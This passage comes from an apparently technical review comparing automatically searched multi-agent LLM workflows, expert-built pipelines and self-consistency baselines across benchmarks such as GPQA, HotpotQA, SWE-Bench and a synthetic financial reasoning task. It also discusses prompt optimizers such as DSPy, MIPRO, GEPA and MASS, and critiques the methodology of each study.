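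A design flaw may explain part of these losses. The orchestrator never received descriptions of the tools it was telling the database agent to use. Its instructions named tools that didn't exist and used the wrong argument names, and only 25% of its instructions to change something went through exactly as written. In a small trial, giving it the descriptions raised that share to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix. The planning agent in the table had the descriptions, so its advantage over the team may come partly from better information. A team without this flaw might lose by much less, or not at all.

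### What pipelines may still offer

People who favour pipelines can accept most of these results and still object to matching tokens, partly because the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time to produce. Four calls that each write 1,000 tokens in parallel finish in about the same time as one such call, while a single chain of 4,000 tokens takes roughly four times as long. Kim and colleagues accept that using more tokens to save time can make sense when someone is waiting for an answer. But self-consistency can also run in parallel, and many pipelines have stages that must run in sequence. In the HumanEval runs with Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's workflow took 55 seconds per problem, compared with 17 for a vote over five samples and under 3 for a single chain of thought.

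The argument for separate contexts has better support. AFlow's score on HotpotQA dropped after the researchers put all its roles into one conversation, and Wang and colleagues found that debate reduced the variety of answers. A call that hasn't seen the other answers can make a different mistake or no mistake. Separate contexts can also keep a long document from crowding out other information, although none of these experiments tested that directly. These points support independent calls more than they support planners and reviewers, and self-consistency already uses independent calls.

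Combining different models is the most promising option in theory, because neither the data processing argument nor the simulation proposition covers it, but the results so far are modest. In a pilot for *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, an AFlow workflow that combined GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 75.1 on HotpotQA, against 74.7 for the best workflow that used Haiku alone. On DROP, it scored two points lower than the best Haiku workflow. When Kim and colleagues mixed models on BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams did 12.6 points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralized teams gained two points, mostly because of the stronger model. These studies tried only a few combinations, and a pipeline that sends easy steps to a cheap model could still save money even if it is no more accurate.

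Finally, a pipeline leaves records that an engineer can inspect. In Tran and Kiela's sequential pipeline, each step writes its result as a message, so an engineer can find the step that went wrong and test it separately. Yang and Shi could measure how often the database agent carried out an order as written because their log recorded the orchestrator's orders and the tool calls separately. But many of the errors they measured arose only because one agent was giving orders to another. A single agent can also log its reasoning and tool calls, and none of these studies tested whether people find mistakes faster in a pipeline's messages.

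## A task built to favour several agents

Few of the comparisons so far set a searched workflow against a pipeline that a person wrote for the same task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with a financial puzzle designed to suit several cooperating LLM calls. With GPT-5, their own pipeline solved nearly all the questions, while most of the automatic systems did no better than a vote over five samples. The researchers also tested the automatic systems on four existing benchmarks.

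### Six frameworks against a five-sample vote

The audit covers six systems that assemble workflows automatically. ADAS and AFlow search for one workflow and use it for every test question. MAS-Zero designs and revises a workflow for each question. MaAS trains a controller that picks operators for each question, and MAS-Orchestra trains a model to hand work to sub-agents, such as one that runs a debate. DyLAN runs four role prompts for up to three rounds and keeps the agents that a language model ranks highest.

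Jwalapuram and colleagues ran these systems with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), HLE-Maths (mathematics from Humanity's Last Exam), SWE-Bench Lite (repairs to real software) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents). Each test set had 166 to 268 questions. The table gives accuracy in percent with GPT-5, and the total cost, including any search.

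| Benchmark | Self-consistency | AFlow | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.3 ($46) | 84.1 ($275) | 87.0 ($39, MaAS) |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9 ($116) | 32.7 ($785) | 38.2 ($1,288, MAS-Zero) |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1 ($286) | 39.1 ($998) | 56.0 ($227, DyLAN) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9 ($67) | 75.8 ($190) | 81.6 ($126, MaAS) |

Self-consistency beat all six systems on three of the four benchmarks. AFlow scored lower than self-consistency on all four and cost roughly three to seven times as much, partly because the one-time cost of its search is spread over so few test questions.

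The exception is HLE-Maths with the stronger models. With GPT-5, most frameworks beat self-consistency. MAS-Zero gained 4.3 points at 11 times the cost, while MAS-Orchestra gained 3.7 points at only about a quarter more cost. With Gemini, DyLAN solved 32.1% of the problems and self-consistency 26.2%, but AFlow solved only 19.1%. With GPT-4o, every method scored below 5%. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a framework's complexity is worthwhile only with a capable model. That's plausible, but MAS-Zero's 4.3-point gain is only about seven of the 168 problems.

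Their statement that self-consistency "consistently outperforms" the frameworks is too strong. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN was cheaper and more accurate than self-consistency with two of the four models. With Gemini, DyLAN scored 87.3% for $57, while self-consistency scored 83.1% for $87.

The self-consistency scores are also somewhat inflated, because the table reports the best result observed for this baseline, not an average over all its runs. Five samples should cost about five times as much as one, but with GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Lite they cost 19 times as much ($286 against $15), probably because the two rows come from different set-ups. It's also unclear how a majority vote works on software repairs, since two correct repairs rarely have the same text.

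The evidence is strongest on BrowseComp-Plus, where self-consistency beat every framework with every model, often by more than five points. But the prompts probably already contained the relevant documents, so this comparison may not have tested search. GPT-4o scored 64% with a single chain of thought, about twice the average of the single agents in Kim and colleagues' study, where the agents had to search for their documents.

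### Who could have bought Nvidia first?

Jwalapuram and colleagues built their financial task, Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning (SMFR), to find out whether unsuitable benchmarks explained the poor results. A program generates each question from real US share prices. The prompt contains price tables for several companies over a 30-day window, some of them irrelevant, and a list of trades by two to six investors. Each investor has some completed trades and one unfinished trade, and the unfinished trades are all in the same stock. The model must name the investor who could have completed their unfinished trade earliest, or latest, and still reached a given profit or loss.

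In the published example, George, Kevin and Michael have each sold Nvidia shares at $184.84 without having bought them. The question is who has the earliest purchase date that gives an overall profit of at least 1%. Answering it takes six steps:

1. Identify the target, the type of price and the rule for comparing investors.
2. Find each investor's trades and the prices on those dates.
3. Add up the profit or loss from the completed trades.
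4. Work backwards to the highest Nvidia price that still reaches the target.
5. Scan the price table for dates on which Nvidia was cheap enough.
6. Compare the investors' dates and name the winner.

Steps 2 to 5 for George don't depend on Kevin or Michael, so separate calls can do them at the same time.

The fourth step is the trickiest. Suppose an investor sold *n* shares at price *S*, and the completed trades cost *C* and made a profit of *R*. Buying the shares at price *p* brings the total profit to *R* + *n*(*S* − *p*) and the total cost to *C* + *np*. For a target of *g* (here 0.01), the purchase price must satisfy

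$$R + n(S-p) \ge g(C + np) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{nS + R - gC}{n(1+g)}$$

George sold 64 shares, had already made $957, and needed $526.27 to cover 1% of the cost of the completed trades. His highest acceptable price is therefore (11,829.76 + 957 − 526.27) / 64.64, or $189.67. The same limit is $181.82 for Michael and $165.97 for Kevin. Nvidia's price met George's limit on December 29 and Michael's from January 20, but never fell to Kevin's, so George wins.

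These limits match the published solution, but the question is ambiguous. A solver might calculate the 1% on the completed trades alone, which would raise George's limit to $191.57. The question also describes each investor as someone who "has not yet bought" the shares, so a solver could reasonably consider only dates after the January 22 sale, although the reference solution accepts earlier ones.

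The dataset has 588 test questions and 16 validation questions. In about 9% of the test questions, no investor qualifies.

### The expert pipeline

The researchers' own pipeline follows the six steps closely. A parser call takes the question and returns the investors' names, the target and the comparison rule in a structured format. A Python program then starts a separate chain of calls for each investor.

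In George's chain, an extractor call finds George's trades and the matching prices. A calculator call receives these figures without the rest of the tables and works out the profit and the price limit. Another extractor call then lists the dates that meet the limit. When every chain has finished, ordinary Python code compares the dates and picks the winner. If each stage takes one call, the question about George, Kevin and Michael needs ten calls.

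The language model still does the arithmetic. The Python program keeps the investors' portfolios separate, passes each result to the right call and compares the final results, so the model never has to keep track of three portfolios at once.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models and the cost with GPT-5. The researchers left out Gemini because the frameworks were so expensive to run with it.

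| System | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Cost, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 18.9 | 48.5 | $147 |
| Self-consistency | 26.1 | 57.0 | $478 |
| DyLAN | 32.7 | 61.3 | $1,190 |
| MAS-Zero | 15.8 | 33.8 | $9,239 |
| AFlow | 20.3 | 56.9 | $901 |
| MaAS | 23.4 | 54.5 | $795 |
| ADAS | 23.6 | 20.2 | $427 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 25.3 | 63.0 | $910 |
| Expert pipeline | 36.1 | 96.5 | $555 |

With GPT-5, the expert pipeline beat self-consistency by 39.5 points and cost only 16% more. With GPT-OSS-120B, it beat self-consistency by 10 points at about a third of the cost. With 588 questions, neither gain is plausibly due to sampling error. Because the GPT-5 costs are so close, that comparison is some of the best evidence that a hand-built pipeline can improve results much more than spending a similar amount on extra samples.

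Three of the automatic results were significantly better than self-consistency: DyLAN's with both models and MAS-Orchestra's with GPT-5. They cost 1.9 to 5 times as much.

The project page for *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* lists lower self-consistency scores (22.4% with GPT-OSS-120B and 49.1% with GPT-5) but almost the same scores for the expert pipeline, which would make the pipeline's lead larger.

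With GPT-4o, the pipeline had no real advantage over self-consistency. It scored 22.6% against 22.1%, a difference of about three questions, and cost 45% more. AFlow scored 19.8% and MAS-Zero 13.2%. Jwalapuram and colleagues explain that GPT-4o kept making retrieval and calculation errors that no arrangement of calls could fix.

These scores may be too low to compare designs. If the scoring program checks only the winner's name, as the example suggests, picking an investor at random would be right about 25% of the time. All the reported GPT-4o scores are lower than that, and self-consistency with GPT-OSS-120B is barely above it. Models can do worse than random guessing if they often answer that nobody qualifies, or if they share a misreading of the question. Reading a few dozen raw outputs would probably show which of these happened.

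### What the expert knew that the search didn't

Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that the task did not cause the frameworks' poor results, since a well-designed pipeline did so well on it. But they designed both the task and the winning pipeline, so they knew in advance the six steps, how the answer key calculates a 1% profit, and which dates it accepts. If their prompts spell out these rules, some of the 39.5-point gain comes from clearer instructions rather than separate calls. Giving the same rules to a single GPT-5 call would test this.

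A second useful baseline would be a single call that can write and run Python. Once a model has copied the right trades out of the prompt, a short program can do the rest. Without this baseline, the experiment can't separate the benefit of several calls from the benefit of ordinary code.

Several frameworks also couldn't have built the expert pipeline. DyLAN has a fixed team whose members all work on the whole question. MaAS chooses from ready-made operators, none of which ran code on this task. MAS-Orchestra's four kinds of sub-agent were chain of thought, self-consistency, Reflexion and debate. AFlow and ADAS write Python, so they could have produced a loop over investors, but nothing in their set-up pointed them towards one.

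The validation set has only 16 questions, so each one is worth 6.25 points. For a workflow with a true accuracy of 57%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points, so a search could easily mistake a slightly worse workflow for a better one.

The searches probably missed such a large improvement because the optimizer never proposed a working version of the better workflow. The small validation set doesn't explain it, because a workflow as good as the expert pipeline would get about 15 of the 16 questions right, compared with about 9 for self-consistency, and AFlow would almost certainly have kept such a workflow if it had tried one. The optimizer had few wrong answers to learn from, and ADAS also had few attempts, because the researchers cut its search with GPT-5 from 30 rounds to 10 to save money.

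The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that people who know a task well can write a far better pipeline than these frameworks find with default settings and 16 examples.

### Roles that changed little

Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that all the agents in DyLAN agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, which left nothing for later rounds to settle. When they replaced DyLAN's physicist, chemist and biologist with generic assistants on GPQA-Diamond, the score rose from 53.4% to 54.4%, a difference of less than two questions, so the job titles seem not to have mattered.

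MAS-Zero produces nine candidate answers, four from standard methods and five from its search, and a verifier call picks one. As the verifier, GPT-4o picked the first candidate, a plain chain of thought, more than 45% of the time. The five search rounds, the most expensive part of the system, supplied fewer than 15% of the final answers. Jwalapuram and colleagues call this a position bias, but the later candidates may have been no better than the first. Shuffling the candidates would have distinguished between these explanations.

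Seven of AFlow's 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is essentially self-consistency with fewer samples. Four of the seven scored below self-consistency with five samples. But the researchers had given AFlow only three operators (a call with a custom prompt, a chain-of-thought call and an ensemble), so an ensemble was the obvious workflow to build.

The evidence on MaAS can also be read more favourably. On BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, about 74% of the operators it activated were plain direct calls, which the researchers describe as a collapse of its routing. Yet MaAS scored highest of the six frameworks on that benchmark with every model, and an adaptive system should make fewer calls when extra ones don't help. MAS-Orchestra, by contrast, almost always chose debate or Reflexion, the two compute-heavy options, even though a debate on an easy question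 is mostly wasted.

The problem with ADAS was its search, in which validation accuracy on GPQA-Diamond often peaked early and then fell. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote to the ADAS researchers about the steadier progress in the original ARC experiments. They learned that those results came from running every candidate on the test set and selecting the highest score, so some of the published improvement may have been luck.

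### Later audits and another task for several agents

Two papers from October 2026, *MAS-Loop* and *MAS-Gate*, partly replicate the audit with different sets of systems. In *MAS-Loop*, five of six automatic systems scored below self-consistency on average, and four scored below a single chain of thought. One of the six, AOrchestra, did much better than self-consistency on the household tasks of ALFWorld, so the ranking depends on the task. *MAS-Gate* also found no consistent advantage for existing systems over single-agent baselines. Each paper introduces a trained orchestrator that beats both. The one in *MAS-Gate* averages 44.7 over seven benchmarks, against 33.3 for the best rival multi-agent system. If independent tests confirm these results, the failures in the audit may be limited to one generation of frameworks.

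In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined 107 comparisons from Jwalapuram and colleagues' paper. On average, the frameworks scored 0.7 points below a single chain of thought and 4.1 below self-consistency. In 75 cases, one of these baselines did at least as well without costing more. A framework was clearly better in 7 cases, and the other 25 were undecided because of the costs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also cautions that the self-consistency scores are the best values observed, so the 4.1-point gap is probably somewhat too large.

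*PACE* also includes an experiment in which no agent has enough information to answer alone. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, must choose among four candidates. Every copy receives four facts that favour the wrong candidate, plus two of the six facts that favour the right one. The copies could find the answer by pooling their facts.

Debate was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and all five copies mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of the questions. A single call that received every fact was right 92.5% of the time and used about 3% as many tokens as debate. Debate did beat a vote among copies that couldn't communicate, which was right only 1.0% of the time with about the same number of tokens. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the debaters' messages with messages from unrelated questions, accuracy rose to 24.8%, so it's hard to attribute debate's advantage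 over voting to what the debaters told each other.

A stronger model might share its facts more reliably. In the financial pipeline, by contrast, a program specifies what each call must return and which call receives the result, so success doesn't depend on one agent identifying which facts another needs.

### Where search beat expert designs

Searches have also beaten expert designs in some comparisons. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over harnesses, the code around a model that controls what is stored, retrieved and put in the prompt. Its optimizer is a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which can read the code, scores and full execution records of all earlier attempts.

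On three text-classification datasets, the harness it found averaged 48.6%, while the best hand-designed system, ACE, averaged 40.9%. Most of the gain came from one dataset about criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On nine datasets not used in the search, the gain was smaller, with the harness averaging 73.1% and ACE 70.2%.

The search also improved on an expert design for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With Opus 4.6, the new harness completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built Terminus-KIRA. This is weaker evidence because the search started from Terminus-KIRA and one other expert design, and used the same 89 tasks that determined the final score. Another hand-built system, ForgeCode, reportedly scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the public code.

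In *HarnessFlow* (2026), a harness found by a tree search with 15 candidates beat OpenAI's hand-engineered Codex harness by an average of 4.7 points. It was also cheaper to run, not counting the cost of the search.

Specialised operators help too. *VFlow* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts AFlow to Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with operators that check syntax and simulate the circuit. On the two halves of a Verilog benchmark, its first attempts were correct 84.3% and 82.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% and 79.3% for PromptV, an existing method for the same task. However, the comparison leaves out VerilogCoder and MAGE, two hand-designed systems whose previously reported scores were above 90%.

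### A fairer contest

The financial task would suit a fairer test because one program generates both the questions and their answers. Jwalapuram and colleagues could have generated 500 validation questions as easily as 16, which would have cut the standard error from about 12 percentage points to about 2. Running every candidate workflow on all 500 would be expensive, but the search could try each one on a few dozen questions and run only the best on the full set.

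The search should also have the parts the expert used, including Python, a structured parser and a way to repeat a chain of calls for each investor. If the expert's prompts contain the exact rules behind the answer key, the search's optimizer should receive them too.

Full records of failed attempts could matter even more. When Lee and colleagues gave their optimizer only the code and scores of earlier attempts, its best harness reached 41.3% on the questions used for the search. Adding written summaries didn't help, but access to the full records raised the best score to 56.7%. On the financial task, such records would show whether a workflow had missed a trade, miscalculated the price limit or compared the dates wrongly, each of which needs a different fix.

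The expert should be someone who didn't write the task, and should get the same validation questions as the search and a fixed number of hours. Both should then be tested on a new version of the task, perhaps one with dividends or trading fees. A pipeline with a separate stage for each of the six steps might need only a new calculator prompt, or it might break completely. The search would have to run again, but it wouldn't need the expert's time.

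## Which parts matter: prompts, structure and shared notes

When a pipeline outperforms a single call, the gain can come from how its calls are connected or from better prompts. AFlow changes both in the same search, and the experts who built the financial pipeline chose both at once. The simplest way to separate the two effects is to keep the structure fixed and change only the prompts.

### DSPy and examples from successful runs

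In *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), engineers build pipelines in Python from modules. Each module has a signature that names its inputs and outputs, such as "context, question -> search_query", which DSPy turns into a basic prompt. The type of module determines how it calls the model. A "Predict" module asks for the output directly, while a "ChainOfThought" module has the model write its reasoning first.

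Compiling then improves the prompts. In the simplest method, the program runs the pipeline on training questions and records what each module received and returned. If the final answer is right, each module's part of the record becomes a candidate worked example for that module's prompt. A successful run on the Mother Love Bone question would supply an example of a good search query, even though the training data contain only the question and the answer "Malfunkshun". A random search then tries sets of these examples and keeps the set that scores best on validation questions. Because the program checks only the final answer when it collects examples, a run with a poor query and a lucky guess can also become an example.

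On 300 GSM8K development questions, compiling raised the accuracy of a GPT-3.5 chain-of-thought program from 50.0% to 80.3%. Compiling also used these questions to help choose the examples, so 80.3% is probably a little too high. On the test set, the compiled program scored 72.9%, about the same as a version whose examples contained human-written reasoning (72.4%).

The score of a program meant to answer directly, with no reasoning, rose from 24.0% to 64.7% after two rounds of compiling. Khattab and colleagues read the compiled prompts and found that the examples had reasoning inside the answer field. The model copied these examples and wrote a chain of thought, even though the code still described a direct answer. The scoring program checked only the last number, so the added reasoning did not make an answer wrong.

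### How MIPRO chooses instructions and examples

MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, tunes instructions as well as examples. It collects examples from successful runs, much as DSPy's simpler method does. A language model then uses these examples, hints and a summary of the dataset to propose several instructions for each module.

Choosing among the combinations of instructions and examples is hard because there are so many. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each module has that many of both, it has 18 × 18 = 324 possible prompts, and a four-module pipeline has 324⁴, or about 11 billion, combinations of prompts.

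MIPROv2 therefore tries a small number of combinations and uses a statistical model to pick the next ones. The model initially treats all candidates as equally promising. After each trial, it shifts towards instructions and examples that appeared in high-scoring combinations. It uses only the scores, so it has no information about why a prompt did badly.

### How GEPA learns from failures

GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues propose as an alternative, has a language model read the failures. It starts with one set of prompts for the pipeline and repeats these steps:

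1. Pick a set of prompts from the pool and one module to improve.
2. Run the pipeline on three training questions, and record that module's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. Give the record to a language model, along with the current prompt, the scores and written feedback, and have it write a better instruction.
4. Run the same three questions again. If the score improves, test the new set on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.

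When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the set with the best average validation score.

The choice in step 1 is meant to preserve different strategies. GEPA finds the sets with the top score on each validation question and drops any set that another one matches or beats on every question. It then picks one of the remaining sets at random, favouring those that lead on many questions. On HotpotQA with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule reached 62.3%, compared with 58.3% for always improving the best set so far. The difference is 12 questions out of 300, which could be luck, but the average gain over four benchmarks was larger, at 6.4 points.

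The HotpotQA pipeline searches Wikipedia with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second query, summarises again and answers. The starting prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is more than a page long and includes instructions to search for a linked person or thing that the summary mentions, because the first search often covers only one of those involved. On the Mother Love Bone question, that would mean searching for Andrew Wood's earlier bands instead of Mother Love Bone again.

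The table gives percentage scores on 300 test questions. Trace and TextGrad also revise prompts using written feedback. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of the prompts. "Merge" combines modules from two successful lineages of prompts.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 38.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | – | 43.3 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 38.0 | – |
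| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| Trace | 60.3 | – |
| TextGrad | 62.3 | – |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| GEPA with merge | 65.7 | 64.3 |

GEPA used 6,871 rollouts with Qwen, where a rollout is one run of the whole pipeline on one question. GRPO used 24,000 and gained one point. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. The validation set had 300 questions, so GEPA found these prompts after testing no more than 22 candidates on the full set.

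GEPA's leads over MIPROv2, 11 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 7 with Qwen, are too large for the choice of test questions to explain. But GEPA received written feedback listing the Wikipedia articles that the pipeline still needed to find at each stage, while MIPROv2 received only scores. TextGrad and Trace also received written feedback, though not separately for each module, and GEPA's lead over TextGrad is smaller, at 6.7 points.

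The 31-point gain from prompts alone is several times AFlow's lead over the best hand-built method on HotpotQA, but it started from one-line prompts. Every score in the table equals a whole number of correct answers out of 300, which suggests all-or-nothing scoring. If so, part of the gain may come from shorter answers. On LiveBench-Math, where the system was a single chain-of-thought call, GEPA added 5.9 points with GPT-4.1 mini and about 3 with Qwen.

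Prompt optimizers have less to gain when the starting prompts are better. Cai and colleagues started from four detailed role prompts that already required a short phrase between answer tags. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of four optimizers raised the HotpotQA score from 61.6% to 62.8%, a gain of six questions out of 500.

### MASS tunes prompts, then structure, then prompts again

*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents MASS, a search that handles prompts and structure in separate stages. It builds workflows from aggregated parallel answers, reflection, debate and, depending on the task, summarising or running code.

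The first stage uses MIPRO to tune a single chain-of-thought call and then the smallest version of each block, such as two answerers and one debater. MASS divides each block's validation score by that of the tuned single call to get its influence, $I$. The second stage samples ten workflows, favouring blocks with a high influence. Each block has a weight of

$$w = \exp(I/0.05)$$

so one that improves the score by 5% has about 2.7 times the weight of one that makes no difference. The order of the blocks is fixed, and a workflow can have at most ten agents. The third stage takes the best workflow and tunes all its prompts together.

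With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average over eight tasks rose 13.5 points, from 65.3 for an untuned chain of thought to 78.8. Zhou and colleagues report that moving from a tuned single call to the best tuned block added about 6 points, searching over structures added 3 more, and the final round of tuning added 2. The remaining gain, about 2.5 points, came from tuning the single call.

These results don't show whether prompts matter most, because the 6-point step changes both prompts and structure. It replaces one call with a block of several and tunes the prompts in that block, which may also run code on programming tasks. Of the 13.5 points gained in total, only about 4.5 come from steps that changed prompts alone, and 3 come from the step that changed structure alone. Depending on how the other 6 points are divided, prompts account for between a third and more than three-quarters of the gain.

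The results on MATH are easier to interpret because the best workflow MASS found there is essentially one of the baselines, self-consistency with nine samples. It has nine parallel answers and an aggregator, without debate or reflection. The baseline scored 77.3% and the MASS version 84.7%. With only 100 test questions, this lead could be chance, but any real difference should come almost entirely from the prompts. On DROP, the MASS workflow used five parallel answers and scored an F1 of 90.5, against 74.1 for ordinary self-consistency with nine. Shorter answers may explain part of the gap.

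Only the workflows for the three programming tasks use reflection, and all of them also run code. This fits the earlier evidence that self-correction works best with outside feedback.

### Keeping the workflows that a search throws away

A search such as AFlow tests 20 workflows and returns one. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead examines all the workflows a search tests to find which features the good ones share.

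Cadet and colleagues ran AFlow's search on logic and number puzzles such as Sudoku and magic squares, each with a program that checks the answer. GPT-5.4 was the optimizer, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano ran inside the workflows without tools. Each search used a fixed set of 20 puzzles of one type and difficulty. The 1,701 completed searches produced 34,020 candidates. They removed 1,031 that wouldn't run and all those for four sliding-tile puzzles that no workflow solved, which left 28,568 workflows for 26 types of puzzle.

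The optimizer could combine six operators. For each one, the table shows the share of workflows that contain it, those workflows' average score (the fraction of puzzles solved), and their average cost to run on 20 puzzles. The shares add up to more than 100% because a workflow can contain several operators.

| Operator | How it works | Share | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each call reads the previous call's output | 47% | 0.14 | $0.14 |
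| Star | Workers answer separately and an aggregator combines the answers | 45% | 0.16 | $0.13 |
| Debate | Workers read each other's answers and revise, then an aggregator decides | 22% | 0.18 | $0.13 |
| SharedMemory | Workers take turns adding to one document, and an aggregator answers from it | 21% | 0.23 | $0.25 |
| DebateWithModerator | A moderator comments after each round of debate and gives the final answer | 12% | 0.19 | $0.19 |
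| StarWithCoordinator | A coordinator instructs the workers, reads their replies and revises its instructions | 9% | 0.16 | $0.24 |

Cadet and colleagues had a language-model agent write programs that extract features from the workflows' code and prompts and predict scores from them. The agent's objective rewarded accurate predictions and penalised extra features. After 300 trials, they had 70 candidate features to test.

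The workflows in one search descend from each other, so many are near-copies. If near-copies appeared in both the data used to find a feature and the data used to test it, almost any feature would seem to replicate. Cadet and colleagues therefore assigned whole searches to the training, validation or test data. The test data contain 4,468 workflows from searches that were not used to choose the features.

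This guards well against overfitting to particular searches. But the test searches used the same puzzles, models and optimizer as the others, so they don't show whether a feature would help on a new kind of puzzle.

### Three differences that held up

For each type of puzzle, Cadet and colleagues compared the average scores of workflows with and without a feature:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{feature}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{no feature}]$$

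The analysis of prompt length compared workflows above and below the median. The effects come from only the 13 of 26 puzzle types on which a model could predict scores from the design features reasonably well. Design visibly mattered on these puzzles, so the typical effect over all 26 types is probably smaller.

The table shows the median difference across puzzle types. The last column shows the number of types for which the held-out difference was clearly in the stated direction.

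| Feature | Training searches | Held-out searches | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated parallel solvers (Star) | −0.036 | −0.045 | 4 of 12 |
| Contains a shared document | +0.072 | +0.135 | 6 of 10 |
| Longer prompts | +0.073 | +0.118 | 6 of 13 |

A difference of +0.135 means 13.5 more puzzles solved out of every 100.

The +0.135 is the advantage of shared documents over all workflows that lack one, although the abstract presents it as the advantage over debate. Based on the operators' average scores, the gap with debate is 0.05, not adjusted for puzzle type.

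The median effect of a shared document appears nearly twice as large on the held-out searches as in training because three of the 13 puzzle types had too few held-out workflows to test. All three had shown modest effects in training. For the other ten types, the training median was already about +0.138. If the missing three had the same effects as in training, the held-out median over all 13 would be about +0.076.

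The +0.118 for longer prompts is also a median. The average difference over the 13 types is smaller, about +0.09 in both the training and the held-out searches. The direction of the difference replicated on all 13 types, which makes this the most consistent of the three results.

### Why these are associations

The optimizer chose the features after reading the code and scores of earlier attempts, rather than at random, so a feature can correlate with high scores without causing them.

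One likely reason is the round in which a workflow appeared. Later workflows descend from parents that scored well, and their prompts have had more chances to grow. Suppose longer prompts do nothing, but 70% of late workflows have them and only 30% of early ones do. If late workflows score 0.10 higher for other reasons, and there are equally many of both, the apparent effect of longer prompts is

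$$(0.70 - 0.30) \times 0.10 = 0.04$$

That's about as large as the Star effect. Cadet and colleagues knew about the problem because their feature-finding agent had tried to use the round number as a feature. They hid the number from the agent, but that doesn't remove its influence on the comparison, and they describe no adjustment for it.

The comparisons also pool easy, medium and hard puzzles of the same type, and both model sizes. If the optimizer used shared documents more often on easier puzzles, the documents' effect would look larger than it is.

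More prompt slots also went with higher scores (+0.059 on held-out searches), but this may partly reflect which operator the workflow used. A SharedMemory worker's prompt can include slots for the problem, the document, the worker's number and the round, while a Star worker's has only one for the problem.

Star's poor result needs particular caution because it seems to contradict the success of self-consistency. The workers ran at temperature 0, and the usage example given to the optimizer had the same prompt for all three Star workers. A workflow that followed the example would get three nearly identical answers, as AFlow's GSM8K workflow probably did. SharedMemory workers each receive a different version of the document, so their outputs can differ even at temperature 0. Part of the shared document's advantage may therefore come from these more varied outputs. In MASS, which used a temperature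 of 0.7, isolated parallel answers were the best design for MATH.

Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are observational and depend on what this optimizer tried, and that prompt length alone may not cause the gain. One could test this directly by taking a few hundred of these workflows, swapping one operator or shortening the prompts at random, and running both the original and changed versions. This would be cheap, since running a workflow on 20 puzzles costs well under a dollar on average.

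### Why shared documents cost more

Workflows with a shared document cost more on average ($0.25 per 20 puzzles, compared with $0.12 without one), mainly because every worker has to read everything written so far.

Suppose the puzzle takes $q$ tokens and each contribution takes $d$. If workers make $K$ contributions and an aggregator then reads the document, the total input is

$$(K+1)\,q + \frac{K(K+1)}{2}\,d$$

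With three workers and two rounds, $K$ is 6 and the input is $7q + 21d$. A debate of the same size also takes seven calls, but in the second round each worker reads only the three current answers, so the input is about $7q + 12d$. A Star with six workers has an input of $7q + 6d$. The input from the document grows with the square of the number of contributions, and with four rounds it reaches $78d$, compared with about $30d$ for the debate.

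The score comparison doesn't adjust for this extra spending. The operator averages suggest that spending alone isn't enough, since workflows with StarWithCoordinator cost almost as much as those with SharedMemory and scored 0.16. A better test would give debate and self-consistency the same budget as the shared document.

### Large gains over one-shot answers

Cadet and colleagues also compare their workflows with single answers from GPT-5.4, which is stronger than the models inside the workflows. On puzzles that involve following directions written in ordinary language, GPT-5.4 solved 10%, while the workflows reportedly averaged 89% and the best one solved them all. On magic squares, GPT-5.4 solved 3% and the workflows averaged 36%.

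These averages are higher than those in the paper's summary of all workflows, which gives a mean of 56% for the directions puzzle and 13% for magic squares. The higher figures may average only the best workflow from each search, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Going by the lower averages, a single GPT-5.4 answer beats the average workflow on 17 of the 26 types of puzzle. On Sudoku, for example, it solved 58% and the average workflow solved 30%.

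Selection also inflates the best workflow's score, which is the highest of about a thousand, because the search used the same small sets of puzzles to choose and score workflows.

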